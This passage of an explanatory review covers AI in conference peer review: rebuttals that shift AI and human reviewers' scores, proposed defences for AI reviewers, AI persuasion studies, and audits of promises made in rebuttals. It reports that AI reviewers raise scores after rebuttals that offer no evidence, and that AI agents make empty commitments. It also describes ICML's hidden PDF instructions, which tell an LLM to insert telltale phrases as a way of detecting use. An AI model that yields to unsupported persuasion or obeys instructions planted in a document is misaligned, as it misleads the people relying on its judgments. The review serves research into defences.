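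Baumann and colleagues describe the last two experiments, both of which require authors to opt in. They also point to less official use of AI reviewers. According to detector labels they checked, AI generated 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, and the scores in those reviews counted like any others. A reviewer who pastes the rebuttal into the chat that produced the review and asks for a new score would come close to repeating Wang and colleagues' experiment on a real paper. This wouldn't have worked at ICLR 2026, because ICLR reset every score after reviewers' identities leaked.

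One AI model can also affect many papers at once. Baumann and colleagues argue that AI models share weaknesses, whereas a trick that fools one human reviewer may fail on the next. A style of rebuttal that reliably raised the scores given by one popular model could work on every reviewer who used that model.

### Defences for AI reviewers

Wang and colleagues propose several defences for AI review systems but tested none of them. They suggest that a system should anchor its judgment to the first review and log every change in its scores, in the weight it gives each criterion and in how favourable it sounds. If the total change during the discussion passes a set limit, a person should check the case. They also suggest adding some randomness to the system's replies, so that authors can't easily learn which wording works.

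The log seems worth having because it would at least show an area chair what changed after the rebuttal. The limit is harder to set. A reviewer that wrongly called a proof invalid ought to change its score a lot when the authors explain the step it missed, so a large change can mean the rebuttal worked properly. The rises in the experiment were small on average, and a limit of one point would probably have missed many of them. But if people had to check every rise, and 81% of papers gained, as in the experiment, a conference the size of AAAI-26 would have about 18,600 papers to check.

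Randomness would make it harder for authors to refine their wording over many attempts. It would be less effective against the rebuttals in the experiment, which needed only one attempt.

Sahu and colleagues suggest telling the AI reviewer explicitly how to handle rebuttals, or prompting it to be adversarial, but they tested neither idea. Results on a related problem are discouraging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) tried different reviewing instructions, and none changed the direction of any effect of writing style on scores.

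Showing the model both sides together may work better. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) reports that LLMs often defer to a challenge that arrives as a follow-up message, but judge more reliably when they see both answers side by side. Similarly, in a pilot by Nguyen and Bagci, a model shown the clean and altered versions of a paper together usually preferred the clean one. A conference could therefore give the criticism and the rebuttal to a fresh model, which has no earlier answer to defend or abandon. That model would still need the paper, and it couldn't verify a new experiment reported in the rebuttal.

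Another option is to require a reason for every score change. *ProReviewer* (2026) presents an AI reviewer that keeps a log of claims, open questions and findings, and links each point in its review to the entries that support it. If a system like this also handled rebuttals, it could raise a score only if the log contained new evidence. A rebuttal without evidence would then not raise the score, but one with an invented result still could, unless the log separated claims the system had checked from claims it had only read.

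Nguyen and Bagci tested a defence against wrong numbers, though it applies to the AI writer rather than the reviewer. Their tool recalculates each number from the raw data. When the check was optional for an AI writer revising a paper, about three planted errors per paper survived, the same as with no check. When it ran automatically after every edit, none survived, even if the writer had instructions to keep the headline results favourable. Authors who use an AI agent could run such a check on a rebuttal before sending it.

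## How rebuttals move human reviewers

Human reviewers raise their scores much less readily than the AI reviewers in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where about four papers in five scored higher after a rebuttal without evidence. At ICLR 2025, only about one human score in four rose, although authors wrote real rebuttals and could report new results.

### How often scores change

In 2024 and 2025, Kargaran and colleagues saved ICLR's scores when the reviews came out and again after the discussions, which gave them before-and-after scores for more than 73,000 reviews. In 2018, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) asked reviewers and authors at its annual meeting to share their texts for research. Gao, Eger and colleagues analysed the shared texts in *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* (2019). The table also includes ICLR 2022, from *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science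 conferences?*, and the language-processing conference EMNLP 2025, from *From peer review nuances to best practices*.

| Conference | Reviews | Score rose | Score fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL 2018 | 3,870 | 6% | 6% | 87% |
| ICLR 2022 | 12,863 | 18% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2024 | 26,878 | 17% | 1% | 81% |
| ICLR 2025 | 46,353 | 23% | 1% | 75% |
| EMNLP 2025 | 3,006 | 30% changed, direction not reported | | 70% |

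At ACL 2018, reviewers were as likely to lower their scores as to raise them, while at ICLR 2025, increases outnumbered decreases by 17 to 1. *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* suggests that reviewers are more generous at ICLR because it publishes their reviews, but this is speculation. ICLR also lets authors revise their papers during the discussion, so some reviewers may have raised their scores because the papers improved.

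The increase from 17% to 23% between ICLR 2024 and 2025 may not be due to AI writing, because reviewers' behaviour also changed. They joined the discussion of 51% of reviews in 2025, up from 40% in 2024. ICLR also ran an experiment in 2025 that offered LLM feedback on about 20,000 reviews, and according to *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), this led reviewers to engage more with rebuttals. The 2026 scores can't show whether AI writing was the cause, because ICLR reset them after the leak.

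Reviewers sometimes change their reviews for reasons other than a rebuttal. Many ICLR reviewers edited their reviews within an hour of seeing the other reviews, mostly to raise their scores. In 2022, scores rose for 2.8% of reviews that authors had not replied to, compared with about 23% of those they had. That gap overstates the effect of replying, since authors often don't reply to reviews that leave little hope of acceptance.

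### Small changes near the line

The most common score change at ICLR was from 5 to 6, which moves a paper from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it. At EMNLP 2025, 24% of scores changed by half a point, and about two thirds of those changes, or about one review in six, crossed or touched a boundary between recommendations. Scores probably cluster around those boundaries anyway, so this doesn't prove that reviewers pay special attention to borderline papers.

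If every score rose by the same amount, the ranking of papers wouldn't change, so Kargaran and colleagues checked how many papers lost their place. Nearly 20% of the papers in the top 30% before the rebuttals had dropped out of it afterwards, and more than 40% of those in the top 5% had dropped out of the top 5%. ICLR's acceptance rate is roughly 30%, but rank is only a proxy for acceptance because area chairs don't simply take the papers with the highest averages. In 2025, 44% of the papers whose average rose were not accepted.

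If AI-written rebuttals raised every paper's score equally, they would waste reviewers' time, but the same papers would be accepted. They do more harm if a strong rebuttal raises a flawed paper's score as much as a sound one's, because flawed papers then take places from sound papers with weaker rebuttals.

### What went with a higher score

To see which replies went with higher scores, Kargaran and colleagues took a sample of 4,000 papers and had GPT-4o label how the authors answered each criticism. They then fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a model that gives each of the three outcomes (rise, fall or no change) a probability. For a rise, the formula is:

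probability of a rise = e<sup>*z*<sub>rise</sub></sup> / (e<sup>*z*<sub>rise</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>same</sub></sup> + e<sup>*z*<sub>fall</sub></sup>)

Each *z* is a weighted sum of features of the review and the reply, with the coefficients as weights. Kargaran and colleagues put all the features on a common scale, where one unit is presumably one standard deviation. The figures in brackets show how much each coefficient varied over ten runs.

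| Feature | Coefficient for a rise | Coefficient for no change | Odds of a rise against no change, per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own first score | −1.01 (0.03) | +0.08 (0.02) | × 0.34 |
| Other reviewers' average first score | +0.55 (0.01) | +0.01 (0.02) | × 1.7 |
| Evidence-backed clarification | +0.23 (0.10) | −0.20 (0.09) | × 1.5 |
| Bare agreement or disagreement | +0.19 (0.09) | −0.14 (0.07) | × 1.4 |
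| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 (0.15) | +0.26 (0.12) | × 0.58 |

The last column is the first coefficient minus the second. For evidence-backed clarification, the difference is 0.43, and e<sup>0.43</sup> is about 1.5. If a review had the usual 23% chance of a higher score, one more unit of evidence would be associated with a chance of about 32%.

Reviewers' scores before the rebuttal matter more. A reviewer who starts with a high score has less room to raise it and less reason to, since the paper may already be likely to be accepted. A reviewer whose colleagues scored the paper higher is more likely to move towards their scores.

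The positive coefficient for bare agreement or disagreement probably means that these replies did less badly than other vague ones. GPT-4o was supposed to use this label only for replies it had also classed as vague defence, which has a coefficient of −0.29. The label covers both "we agree" and "we disagree", so it can't show how rebuttals without evidence fared. A separate coefficient for disagreeing with the reviewer is −0.15, but it varied by 0.13 between runs.

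The coefficients for types of reply all varied a lot. GPT-4o's labels matched human ones 81% of the time, but the true figure may be lower because Kargaran and colleagues measured agreement on the same ten papers they used to choose the best instructions. They describe all these results as correlations. Authors with strong papers usually have more evidence to offer, so a reviewer may be responding to the paper rather than the reply.

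The biggest problem is that the label "evidence-backed clarification" covers both references to tables in the paper and new experiments and figures reported in the rebuttal. GPT-4o read the discussion without checking whether anyone had run those experiments, so an invented result would also get the label. The regression therefore shows that scores rose more often after replies that seemed to contain evidence, but it can't show whether reviewers can tell a grounded claim from an unverifiable one.

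### Length, courtesy and specifics

*What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* examined features of rebuttals that an LLM can easily produce. Scores rose in 36% of cases where the authors' replies were among the longest third, compared with 9% for the shortest third. They rose in 34% of cases for the most polite third and 14% for the least polite. For replies with references, the figure was 28%, compared with 19% for those without.

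Raised scores may partly cause the longer, more polite replies, rather than result from them. The word counts include everything the authors wrote during the discussion, and authors usually thank a reviewer who has just raised a score, which makes their side of the exchange longer and more polite. Long replies also contain more polite phrases simply because they are long.

Courtesy seemed to matter less at ACL 2018. Gao and colleagues used software to score each reply for politeness, specificity and convincingness, then tried to predict whether the reviewer would change the score. For papers near the borderline, reviewers were less likely to lower their scores when the reply contained a very polite sentence, but hardly more likely to raise them. They conclude that authors can't sneak a paper in through social effects.

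Specific replies looked more useful. Replies that preceded a higher score tended to point to particular lines and tables, while those that preceded a lower score more often said "will add more". Gao and colleagues also rated replies to about 300 criticisms by hand. The weak replies were usually polite, admitted the problem and promised vaguely to deal with it, while the strong ones gave line numbers and figures and often disagreed with the reviewer.

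This is at most weak support for DRPG's design, which stops the system from conceding anything. Gao and colleagues had no formal definition of quality and rated each reply by how good it seemed to them. The authors who disagreed may also have had better papers to defend.

The wording and length of the replies added little to predictions of score changes. On a measure where always guessing "no change" scores 0.30, predictions based on the reviewers' scores alone reached 0.53, those based on the replies' wording and length alone reached 0.34, and those based on both reached 0.54. The data are limited, with only 80 rises and 60 falls in this part of the study, and only 31% of authors had agreed to share their replies. Authors embarrassed by a reply may have been less willing to share it.

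### Persuaded by the authors or by each other

Reviewers' scores usually move closer together during the discussion. At ICLR 2025, the average gap between two reviewers' scores for the same paper shrank by 9%, and by 48% for papers accepted as oral presentations. Gao and colleagues call this conformity and propose hiding reviewers from one another, so that each responds only to the authors.

Agreement doesn't have to mean conformity. If a rebuttal clears up one reviewer's misunderstanding, that reviewer will raise a low score towards the others. The reviewers have also now read each other's reviews, and one review may contain a good point that the others missed.

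Experiments can separate these explanations, but their results so far conflict. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) cites one experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious colleagues, and a randomised trial at ICML that found no herding in reviewers' discussions. If reviewers conform strongly, a misleading rebuttal needs to convince only one influential reviewer to sway the others.

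### Do reviewers cling to their first score?

Authors often complain that reviewers ignore good rebuttals. One possible reason is anchoring, the tendency to start from a first estimate and adjust it too little. Liu and colleagues tested this with 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, who each reviewed the same invented paper during a half-hour video call.

The paper's main result appeared in an animated graph. In the control group, the animation worked and showed a method improving a rating from 2.21 to 2.63. In the other group, the animation froze on its first frame, which showed an improvement to only 2.23. After these participants submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, asked them to reload the page and let them revise their scores.

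This deception avoided a problem with ordinary rebuttals, where a reviewer may fairly keep the score low because the authors made the mistake they are correcting. Reviewers could not blame the authors for a broken web page, so without anchoring, the revised scores should have matched the control group's.

| | Frozen graph | After the correction | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (1–10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |
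| Score for the evaluation (1–4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |

They nearly did, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. In the corrected group, 15 of 54 participants (28%) changed their overall score, and all of them raised it. That rate is close to the one at real conferences, which suggests that reviewers can leave most scores unchanged without being stubborn. Many may feel that the new information doesn't change their view of the paper.

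The trial was too small to rule out anchoring. Liu and colleagues measured the gap between groups as the chance that a random control score is higher than a random score from the other group, with ties split evenly, so 50% means no gap. With the frozen graph, the figure for the overall score was 59%. After the correction, it was 50%, but the 95% interval ran from 40% to 61%, so reviewers may have hardly adjusted at all. There is stronger evidence that they adjusted the evaluation score, because the top of its interval was 59%, below the 64% measured with the frozen graph.

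Participants also had less to defend than real reviewers. They had no area chair, no colleagues watching and no authors telling them they were wrong. They also saw the corrected result for themselves, so the trial shows something about how people respond to evidence they can see, but very little about how they respond to a written claim that such evidence exists.

### AI persuasion of the general public

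Much larger trials have tested whether AI can change people's minds about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 LLMs talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with people who had no such conversation, they moved about 9 points on average towards the position the model was assigned to argue.

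Models were more persuasive when told to use facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to people's moral values. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Using personal information about the participant added less than half a point. That result casts some doubt on RebuttalAgent's central idea of profiling the reviewer, although a reviewer's technical objections may be more useful to know than a voter's age and party.

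The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims using an LLM with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The LLM rated 81% of the claims accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information in its arguments, GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share rated accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

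They also estimated what would happen with the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16.0% | 29.7% |

False claims may not be more persuasive than true ones. Once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims, the number of inaccurate ones made no detectable difference to persuasion. They also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

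So the falsehoods look like a by-product of making more claims. This is only slightly reassuring for peer review, because an author who asks an LLM for a more convincing rebuttal may get a less accurate one without intending to mislead anyone. Ruan and Gurevych saw the same pattern when they had models revise rebuttals. False claims can persuade readers as well as true ones do if readers don't notice which are false.

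AI can also out-argue skilled persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), it beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 percentage points and the winners of a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It also beat professional canvassers and elite debaters, but coached experts could match it when it was held to human speed and length. Authors have days to write a rebuttal and must keep to a character limit, so AI's advantage over a skilled author may be smaller in peer review.

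A rebuttal is also more like a single message than a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. ICML's format falls somewhere in between, because it allows one reply and one answer after the rebuttal. ICLR's longer discussions give an AI more chances to persuade reviewers.

AI persuasion that has a large effect in a survey can have almost none in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a single open conversation in a survey moved people's views on universal basic income by about half a point on a five-point scale. Eight weeks of covert persuasion during ordinary use had a tenth of that effect. Reviewers are more like the survey participants, because their job is to read the argument.

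### Why expert reviewers may be different

Reviewers have several defences against persuasion that survey participants lack. They know the field, have the paper in front of them and have already written down what they think is wrong with it. At ICML, they also have to explain their final score to the area chair, whereas a survey participant chatting about tax policy can move a few points along a scale without giving a reason.

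A reviewer also knows that the authors want the paper accepted, but knowing this may not make the reviewer much harder to persuade. In a trial of AI shopping assistants (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026), people chose the promoted product 61% of the time when the AI tried to persuade them. A "Sponsored" label and an advance warning lowered that only to 55%.

Confident advice can mislead even experts, though experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

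Peer review differs from the radiology study in three ways that should make reviewers harder to sway. The radiologists had just seen the system get ten cases right in a row, and they had no reason to think it was biased toward a particular answer. They also saw each suggestion before committing themselves, whereas a reviewer reads the rebuttal after taking a position in writing. But a radiologist can look at the whole image, while a reviewer can't look at an experiment that exists only in the rebuttal.

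### The missing trial

No published trial seems to have given reviewers AI-written and human-written rebuttals to the same review and recorded how their scores changed. In the closest tests, outside annotators rated generated replies, except in the study by Ma and colleagues, where the papers' own authors rated them.

Conferences should welcome AI-written rebuttals if they raise scores only when the reviewer was wrong. A useful trial would therefore have to establish which criticisms are correct, as well as whether AI raises scores. Volunteers could submit unpublished papers with their code and data, and reviewers from the same subfield could review them as usual. A separate panel with access to the code and data would then decide whether each reviewer's main criticism was right.

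For each review, the organisers would prepare four replies, and chance would decide which one the reviewer received:

| Reply | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| A request to reconsider, with no argument | How far scores move on any second look |
| The authors' own rebuttal | The effect of rebuttals as authors write them now |
| An AI rebuttal based on the authors' notes | The effect of AI writing when the facts come from the authors |
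| An AI rebuttal based only on the paper and the review | The effect of letting AI supply the argument as well |

The replies should be about equally long, since longer replies tend to get higher scores. Reviewers shouldn't know who wrote each reply. Afterwards, they should say whether they still believe their main criticism, because a score for the whole paper may not show that they changed their mind about one point.

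The most important number is the difference between AI's effect on reviewers whose criticism was right and its effect on those whose criticism was wrong. Suppose the authors' own rebuttals raise 23% of scores in both groups. If AI raised that to 33% for correct criticisms and left it at 23% for mistaken ones, a trial would need roughly 600 reviews for each of the four combinations of rebuttal and criticism, or 2,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That total is far larger than Liu and colleagues' 108 participants, but it's about 5% of the reviews at one ICLR. The other two replies would need more reviews.

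A conference could also run a simpler trial during a real review round by giving a random half of willing authors an AI writing tool. Authors would approve every word, so nobody would have to submit a rebuttal they disagreed with. The trial would show how much access to AI changes scores and decisions, but organisers would need to check a sample of the reviewers' criticisms afterwards to learn whether the changes were deserved.

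ICML has already run a similar experiment with reviewers, randomly assigning some of them to a conservative or a permissive policy on LLM use (*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, 2026). A detector classed 48% of reviews under the conservative policy as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive one. The policy clearly changed reviewers' behavior, but much less than its wording would lead one to expect.

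Authors without the tool could also use ChatGPT, so the tool's measured effect would be smaller than the effect of AI writing itself. The organisers would have to ask every author how they wrote their rebuttal. They should also assign the tool to whole papers rather than to single reviews, because reviewers of the same paper read each other's discussions.

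## Audits of promises made in rebuttals

A reviewer may raise a score because the authors promised another experiment, and anyone can check for that experiment once the final paper is out. In *Commitment Checklist*, Chen and Gurevych (2026) used LLMs to make this check for ICLR 2025 and EMNLP 2024, and report that authors left about a quarter of their commitments unfulfilled.

Kong and colleagues already cite that figure in their survey and argue that people who evaluate rebuttal systems should also check whether authors keep their promises. But the figure depends heavily on what counted as a promise, which version of each paper the models read, and how often the models were wrong.

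### How the audit worked

Gemini 2.5 Pro read each rebuttal alongside the reviewers' comments and copied the commitments word for word. A preview version of Gemini 3 then checked the final paper for the promised content. A further step sorted the unfulfilled commitments by type, such as missing experiments, unreleased code or uncorrected typos.

| | ICLR 2025 | EMNLP 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Commitments | 84,739 | 4,320 |
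| Average per paper | 11.8 | 4.1 |
| Unfulfilled | about 24% | about 27% |
| Missing experiments, as a share of the unfulfilled | 28% | 32% |

ICLR's format may explain some of the difference in numbers, since ICLR let authors post as many comments as they liked over two weeks.

Missing experiments are the largest group of broken promises, but that may only be because authors promise more experiments than anything else. Chen and Gurevych sorted only the unfulfilled commitments, so they can't say what share of promised experiments were never delivered. They also rate severity by type alone, so a baseline that the decision on the paper depended on counts the same as one more dataset for an appendix.

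### "We have added" counts as a promise

The instructions for extracting commitments are broad enough to cover "We will add", "We have added" and even "We push this to future work", which means the authors won't do it now. This breadth matters a lot for ICLR because authors could upload revised papers until 27 November 2024, well before the decisions. Many of the changes were presumably already in the paper when the authors described them.

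In *RbtAct*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) matched 75,542 criticisms from ICLR 2024 to the replies they received and had GPT-5 label each reply. Paper authors reported a change already made in 44.3% of replies, gave a specific plan in 10.0% and made a vague promise in 2.7%. Nearly all the other replies defended the paper without changing it. So only about 22% of the replies that mentioned a revision were promises, or two per paper.

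If ICLR 2025 had the same mix, about 2.6 of the 11.8 commitments per paper would be real promises. But the audit counted about 2.8 per paper as unfulfilled. Unless authors broke nearly every promise, some of the unfulfilled items must be changes they said they had already made. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover different years and count differently.

The 24% combines different kinds of missing item, and the differences matter. Authors who promise an ablation and run out of time have let the reviewer down, but writing "we have added an ablation" when there isn't one is a false claim made before the decision. An item described as already added can also be missing for innocent reasons, if the authors later cut the passage for space or the model overlooked it.

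### Papers with no camera-ready version

Chen and Gurevych audited 7,192 ICLR papers and say they compared rebuttals with camera-ready versions. But ICLR accepted only 3,704 of its 11,603 submissions, according to its *2025 Fact Sheet* (2025), so at least 3,488 of the audited papers, nearly half, never had a camera-ready version.

*Commitment Checklist* doesn't explain which version it used when a paper had no final version. The most likely candidate is the last file the authors uploaded, which for a rejected paper would usually date from the November discussion. If those authors had promised a change "in the final version", they had no opportunity to make it there.

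This could change the result a lot. Suppose the audit covered every accepted paper and commitments were spread evenly across the audited papers. If 10% of commitments went unfulfilled in accepted papers and 39% in the rest, the overall rate would still be 24%. Publishing separate rates for accepted and rejected papers would show how much the two groups differ.

The EMNLP figure is safer in this respect. It covers roughly 1,050 papers from a collection that includes camera-ready files, according to *ARR Data Collection Initiative 2024* (Lu, Dycke and colleagues, 2025). Authors and reviewers donated the texts through ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for language-processing conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *New Streamlined and More Comprehensive Peer-review Data Collection Protocol* (2024) explains that authors now choose whether to donate when they submit a paper, and can change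 their minds during reviewing. Earlier rounds asked only after the acceptance decision, which skewed the data towards accepted papers. Even under the new rules, people who donate their rebuttals may be better than average at keeping promises, so the rate for EMNLP as a whole could be higher than 27%.

### What the checker's mistakes could do to the result

Chen and Gurevych tested the models' judgments on 600 items, using paid annotators recruited through Prolific. The annotators accepted the human reference answers 73% of the time, and the models scored 74–78%. Chen and Gurevych conclude that the models come close to human agreement. That seems fair, but that level of agreement is a low standard for measuring something that happens about a quarter of the time.

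Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt an old formula from medical screening that corrects a rate for a judge's mistakes. Applied to broken promises, it is:

true rate = (reported rate − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *m*)

Here *a* is the share of kept promises that the checker wrongly flags as broken, and *m* is the share of broken promises that it misses. If both were 25% and authors kept every promise, the checker would still flag 25 out of 100, slightly more than the 24% in the audit. The ICLR result would then be consistent with almost no broken promises. If both were 10%, the true rate of broken promises would be (0.24 − 0.10) / 0.80, or about 18%.

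| Kept promises wrongly flagged | Broken promises missed | True rate if 24% reported (ICLR) | True rate if 27% reported (EMNLP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | about 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 21% |
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 24% |
| 5% | 40% | 35% | 40% |

The last row is there because the checker may well be too lenient. Its instructions include the final paper, the promises and the reviewers' comments, but not the paper as submitted. If authors promise to clarify their loss function and change nothing, the model may find the old explanation and mark the promise as fulfilled. The checker is also likely to miss some promises that were kept, and Chen and Gurevych mention promised changes that authors paraphrased, moved to an appendix or put in a figure.

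The published accuracy may not equal the error rate in this formula, because it is a single number that doesn't separate false alarms from misses. The annotators also rejected human answers about as often as the models' answers, so much of the shortfall may come from ambiguous promises or from annotators who didn't know the field. The first row isn't evidence that authors keep nearly all their promises, but the published accuracy can't rule that out.

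Experts could have answered this by labelling the 600 items. If they had found, say, 150 broken promises and 450 kept ones, and the error rate was 10% each way, the corrected ICLR rate would have been accurate to within about three percentage points.

### Innocent reasons for a broken promise

Chen and Gurevych avoid accusing anyone of bad faith. A promised experiment may give a negative result or prove infeasible, and authors may have little time before the camera-ready deadline. Reviewers also ask for many experiments, and authors can feel they have to promise more to get a better score.

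The deadline explanation fits EMNLP better than ICLR. EMNLP announced acceptances on 20 September 2024 and required final papers by 3 October, 13 days later. ICLR gave authors just over seven weeks, from 22 January to 14 March 2025. If time were the main problem, EMNLP authors should have broken far more of their promises, yet the reported rates differ by only three percentage points. This is a weak test, though, given the doubts about the ICLR figure.

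A negative result is a weaker excuse for leaving out a promised experiment. Suppose a reviewer raised a score because the authors promised to compare their method with a newer baseline, and the baseline won. Leaving out the comparison may be understandable, but readers of the accepted paper needed that result more than any other. The audit records only "fulfilled" or "not fulfilled", so it treats this case the same as an experiment nobody ran. Chen and Gurevych recommend finer labels that would separate the two and give credit for partly kept promises.

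### Does AI lead authors to promise more?

Chen and Gurevych's audit can't show whether AI use leads to more unkept promises, because it doesn't separate AI-written rebuttals from human-written ones. There are reasons to suspect that AI use does have this effect. The judge that He and colleagues built for RebuttalAgent gives points for commitments, and LLMs readily make promises in other settings. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of AI agents, found that close to half of the responses to follow-up requests failed in a simple set-up with each open-weight model tested, though a frontier model largely deferred instead. But some rebuttal tools discourage promises, and DRPG's instructions forbid promises of new work.

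To show that AI raises the number of promises, researchers would need to know which rebuttals were written with AI. They would also have to exclude statements of finished changes, such as "we have added", and count promises per criticism, since a longer rebuttal may answer more criticisms. Comparing rebuttals from before and after ChatGPT would be easy but unconvincing, because conferences have also changed their length limits and discussion rules. A randomised trial of an AI writing tool would be better, if its organisers counted the promises in both groups and later compared each final paper with its submission to see whether the promises were kept.

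An audit would need to measure the number of broken promises per paper as well as the share. Suppose authors normally make two promises per paper and break a quarter of them. If AI raised the number of promises to three and authors still broke a quarter, the number of broken promises would rise by half. An author who approved an AI draft in a hurry might not remember the promises in it.

### The Author Commitment Checklist

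Chen and Gurevych propose an Author Commitment Checklist, mainly to remind authors of promises they might otherwise forget. Before the decision, an LLM would extract the commitments from the rebuttal in the authors' own words, and the conference could show authors the list. After acceptance, the authors would run the tool on a draft of the camera-ready version. It would give a provisional verdict on each promise, with the evidence it found, and the authors would submit their answers with the final paper.

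In one sample entry, the authors had promised to evaluate their system on a dataset called MovieCoref. The tool reports that it can't find the name in the paper and lists the three datasets it did find. The authors can then:

- confirm that they kept the promise and point to the section or table
- say that they didn't keep it and briefly explain why
- report that the system made a mistake

Authors can override the verdict. A conference could also run the tool itself after the deadline and send the results to authors for confirmation. Program chairs could see totals, such as the number of serious unfulfilled promises, and might use them when acceptance is conditional on changes.

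Another sample entry concerns a promise to make a sentence more concise, and the tool reports that the sentence hasn't changed. The audit's instructions couldn't support that verdict because they don't supply the earlier version. A working checklist would need both the earlier and the revised versions.

Chen and Gurevych estimate the cost at $0.0278 per EMNLP paper, or about $100 for as many papers as ICLR accepted in 2025. ICLR papers would cost somewhat more because they come with more commitments, but the total would still be tiny for a conference.

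The larger burden is the time authors would spend correcting false flags. If the checker wrongly flagged 10% of kept commitments, missed 10% of broken ones, and flagged 24% of all commitments, about a third of its flags would be wrong. An ICLR author would have to correct about one false flag per paper, a minor nuisance. The same errors would be much more serious if chairs used the flag totals to hold back papers without reading the authors' corrections.

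The checklist also comes too late to protect the decision, because by the time the authors make their changes, the reviewer has raised the score and the paper has been accepted. It does nothing about promises in rejected papers. It could still discourage empty promises if authors knew in advance that they would be asked about them. But authors might respond by promising less clearly, since "we agree this is important" commits them to nothing and wouldn't be on the checklist. Chen and Gurevych acknowledge this risk and say a conference would have to run a trial to measure it.

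### Has anyone tried it?

No conference seems to have adopted the checklist so far, but AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, enforces one kind of promise. Its 2026 *Camera-Ready Paper Instructions* required any promised code or data to be available by the camera-ready deadline, or the conference might exclude the paper. This is an easy promise to start with, because an organiser only has to open a link to see whether anything is there.

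Later research has begun to fill some of the gaps. *AutoSupervision* (2026) follows each concern from the review to the authors' response and then to evidence of a change in the manuscript, which should help distinguish revisions from passages that were already there.

Finding a promised table doesn't show that its numbers are real, and checking them takes far more work. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce 133 results from conference papers and raised problems with the authors. Fully reproducing 68 of the results would have taken more time or computing resources than the agents had. The code ran successfully for 48 results, but for three of them the output was mismatched or incomplete enough to need action from the authors.

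## Surveys and case reports from conferences

Nobody seems to have published even a rough count of AI-written rebuttals. Several groups have run AI-text detectors on conference papers and reviews, but apparently not on authors' replies, although ICLR publishes the replies on the same web pages.

### Papers and reviews, but not rebuttals

Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, scanned about 19,000 papers and 70,000 reviews from ICLR 2026. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) ran another detector, MELD, on almost 300,000 ICLR reviews from 2020 to 2027, and it flagged close to 45% of those from 2026. NeurIPS used Pangram's detector on its 2026 position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results.

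These rates vary too much between kinds of text to be applied to rebuttals. Sharma and colleagues used the same word-frequency method on papers and reviews from ICLR 2025, and found substantial LLM text in 3% of the papers and 27% of the reviews. Pangram's tool gave its maximum AI score to 28% of the NeurIPS position papers, but it had classed only about 1% of ICLR 2026's accepted papers as AI-generated. Rebuttals are written by authors, like papers, but in a hurry, like many reviews, so a rate taken from either could be badly wrong.

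Counting AI-written rebuttals wouldn't be hard. Gusev set MELD's threshold so that only one in a thousand reviews from before 2023 would exceed it, and someone could do the same with ICLR's old rebuttals. The count would be harder to interpret, because MELD also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an LLM had only polished. Flagged rebuttals would therefore include both authors who had an LLM correct their English and authors who had one write their arguments. Disclosure could separate the two groups. ICLR required authors to disclose any LLM use in its 2026 round, but its later retrospective gives no tally.

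### Three estimates of the same behaviour

The method can change the answer enormously. At ICML 2026, one group of reviewers worked under a conservative policy that banned LLMs altogether. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* reports three ways of estimating how many used one anyway:

| Method | Result under the ban |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in each PDF, telling an LLM to insert two unusual phrases | about 1.5% of reviews contained them |
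| Anonymous survey after the conference | 22.5% of reviewers admitted using an LLM |
| Pangram's detector, on a sample | about 48% of reviews looked at least partly AI-written |

The hidden instructions catch only reviewers who upload the file to an LLM and leave the planted phrases in their reviews. The survey relies on honest answers and left out the reviewers ICML had already caught. The detector may count a review as AI-written when an LLM only tidied the prose. Surveying authors and running a detector on their rebuttals would probably produce a similar mismatch.

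### What ICML's reviewers and chairs reported

The survey received 1,486 responses in July 2026, from about 7% of the people who had reviewed or overseen papers. Of the reviewers who responded, 50.5% had used an LLM at some point, mostly to polish their own text or understand the paper.

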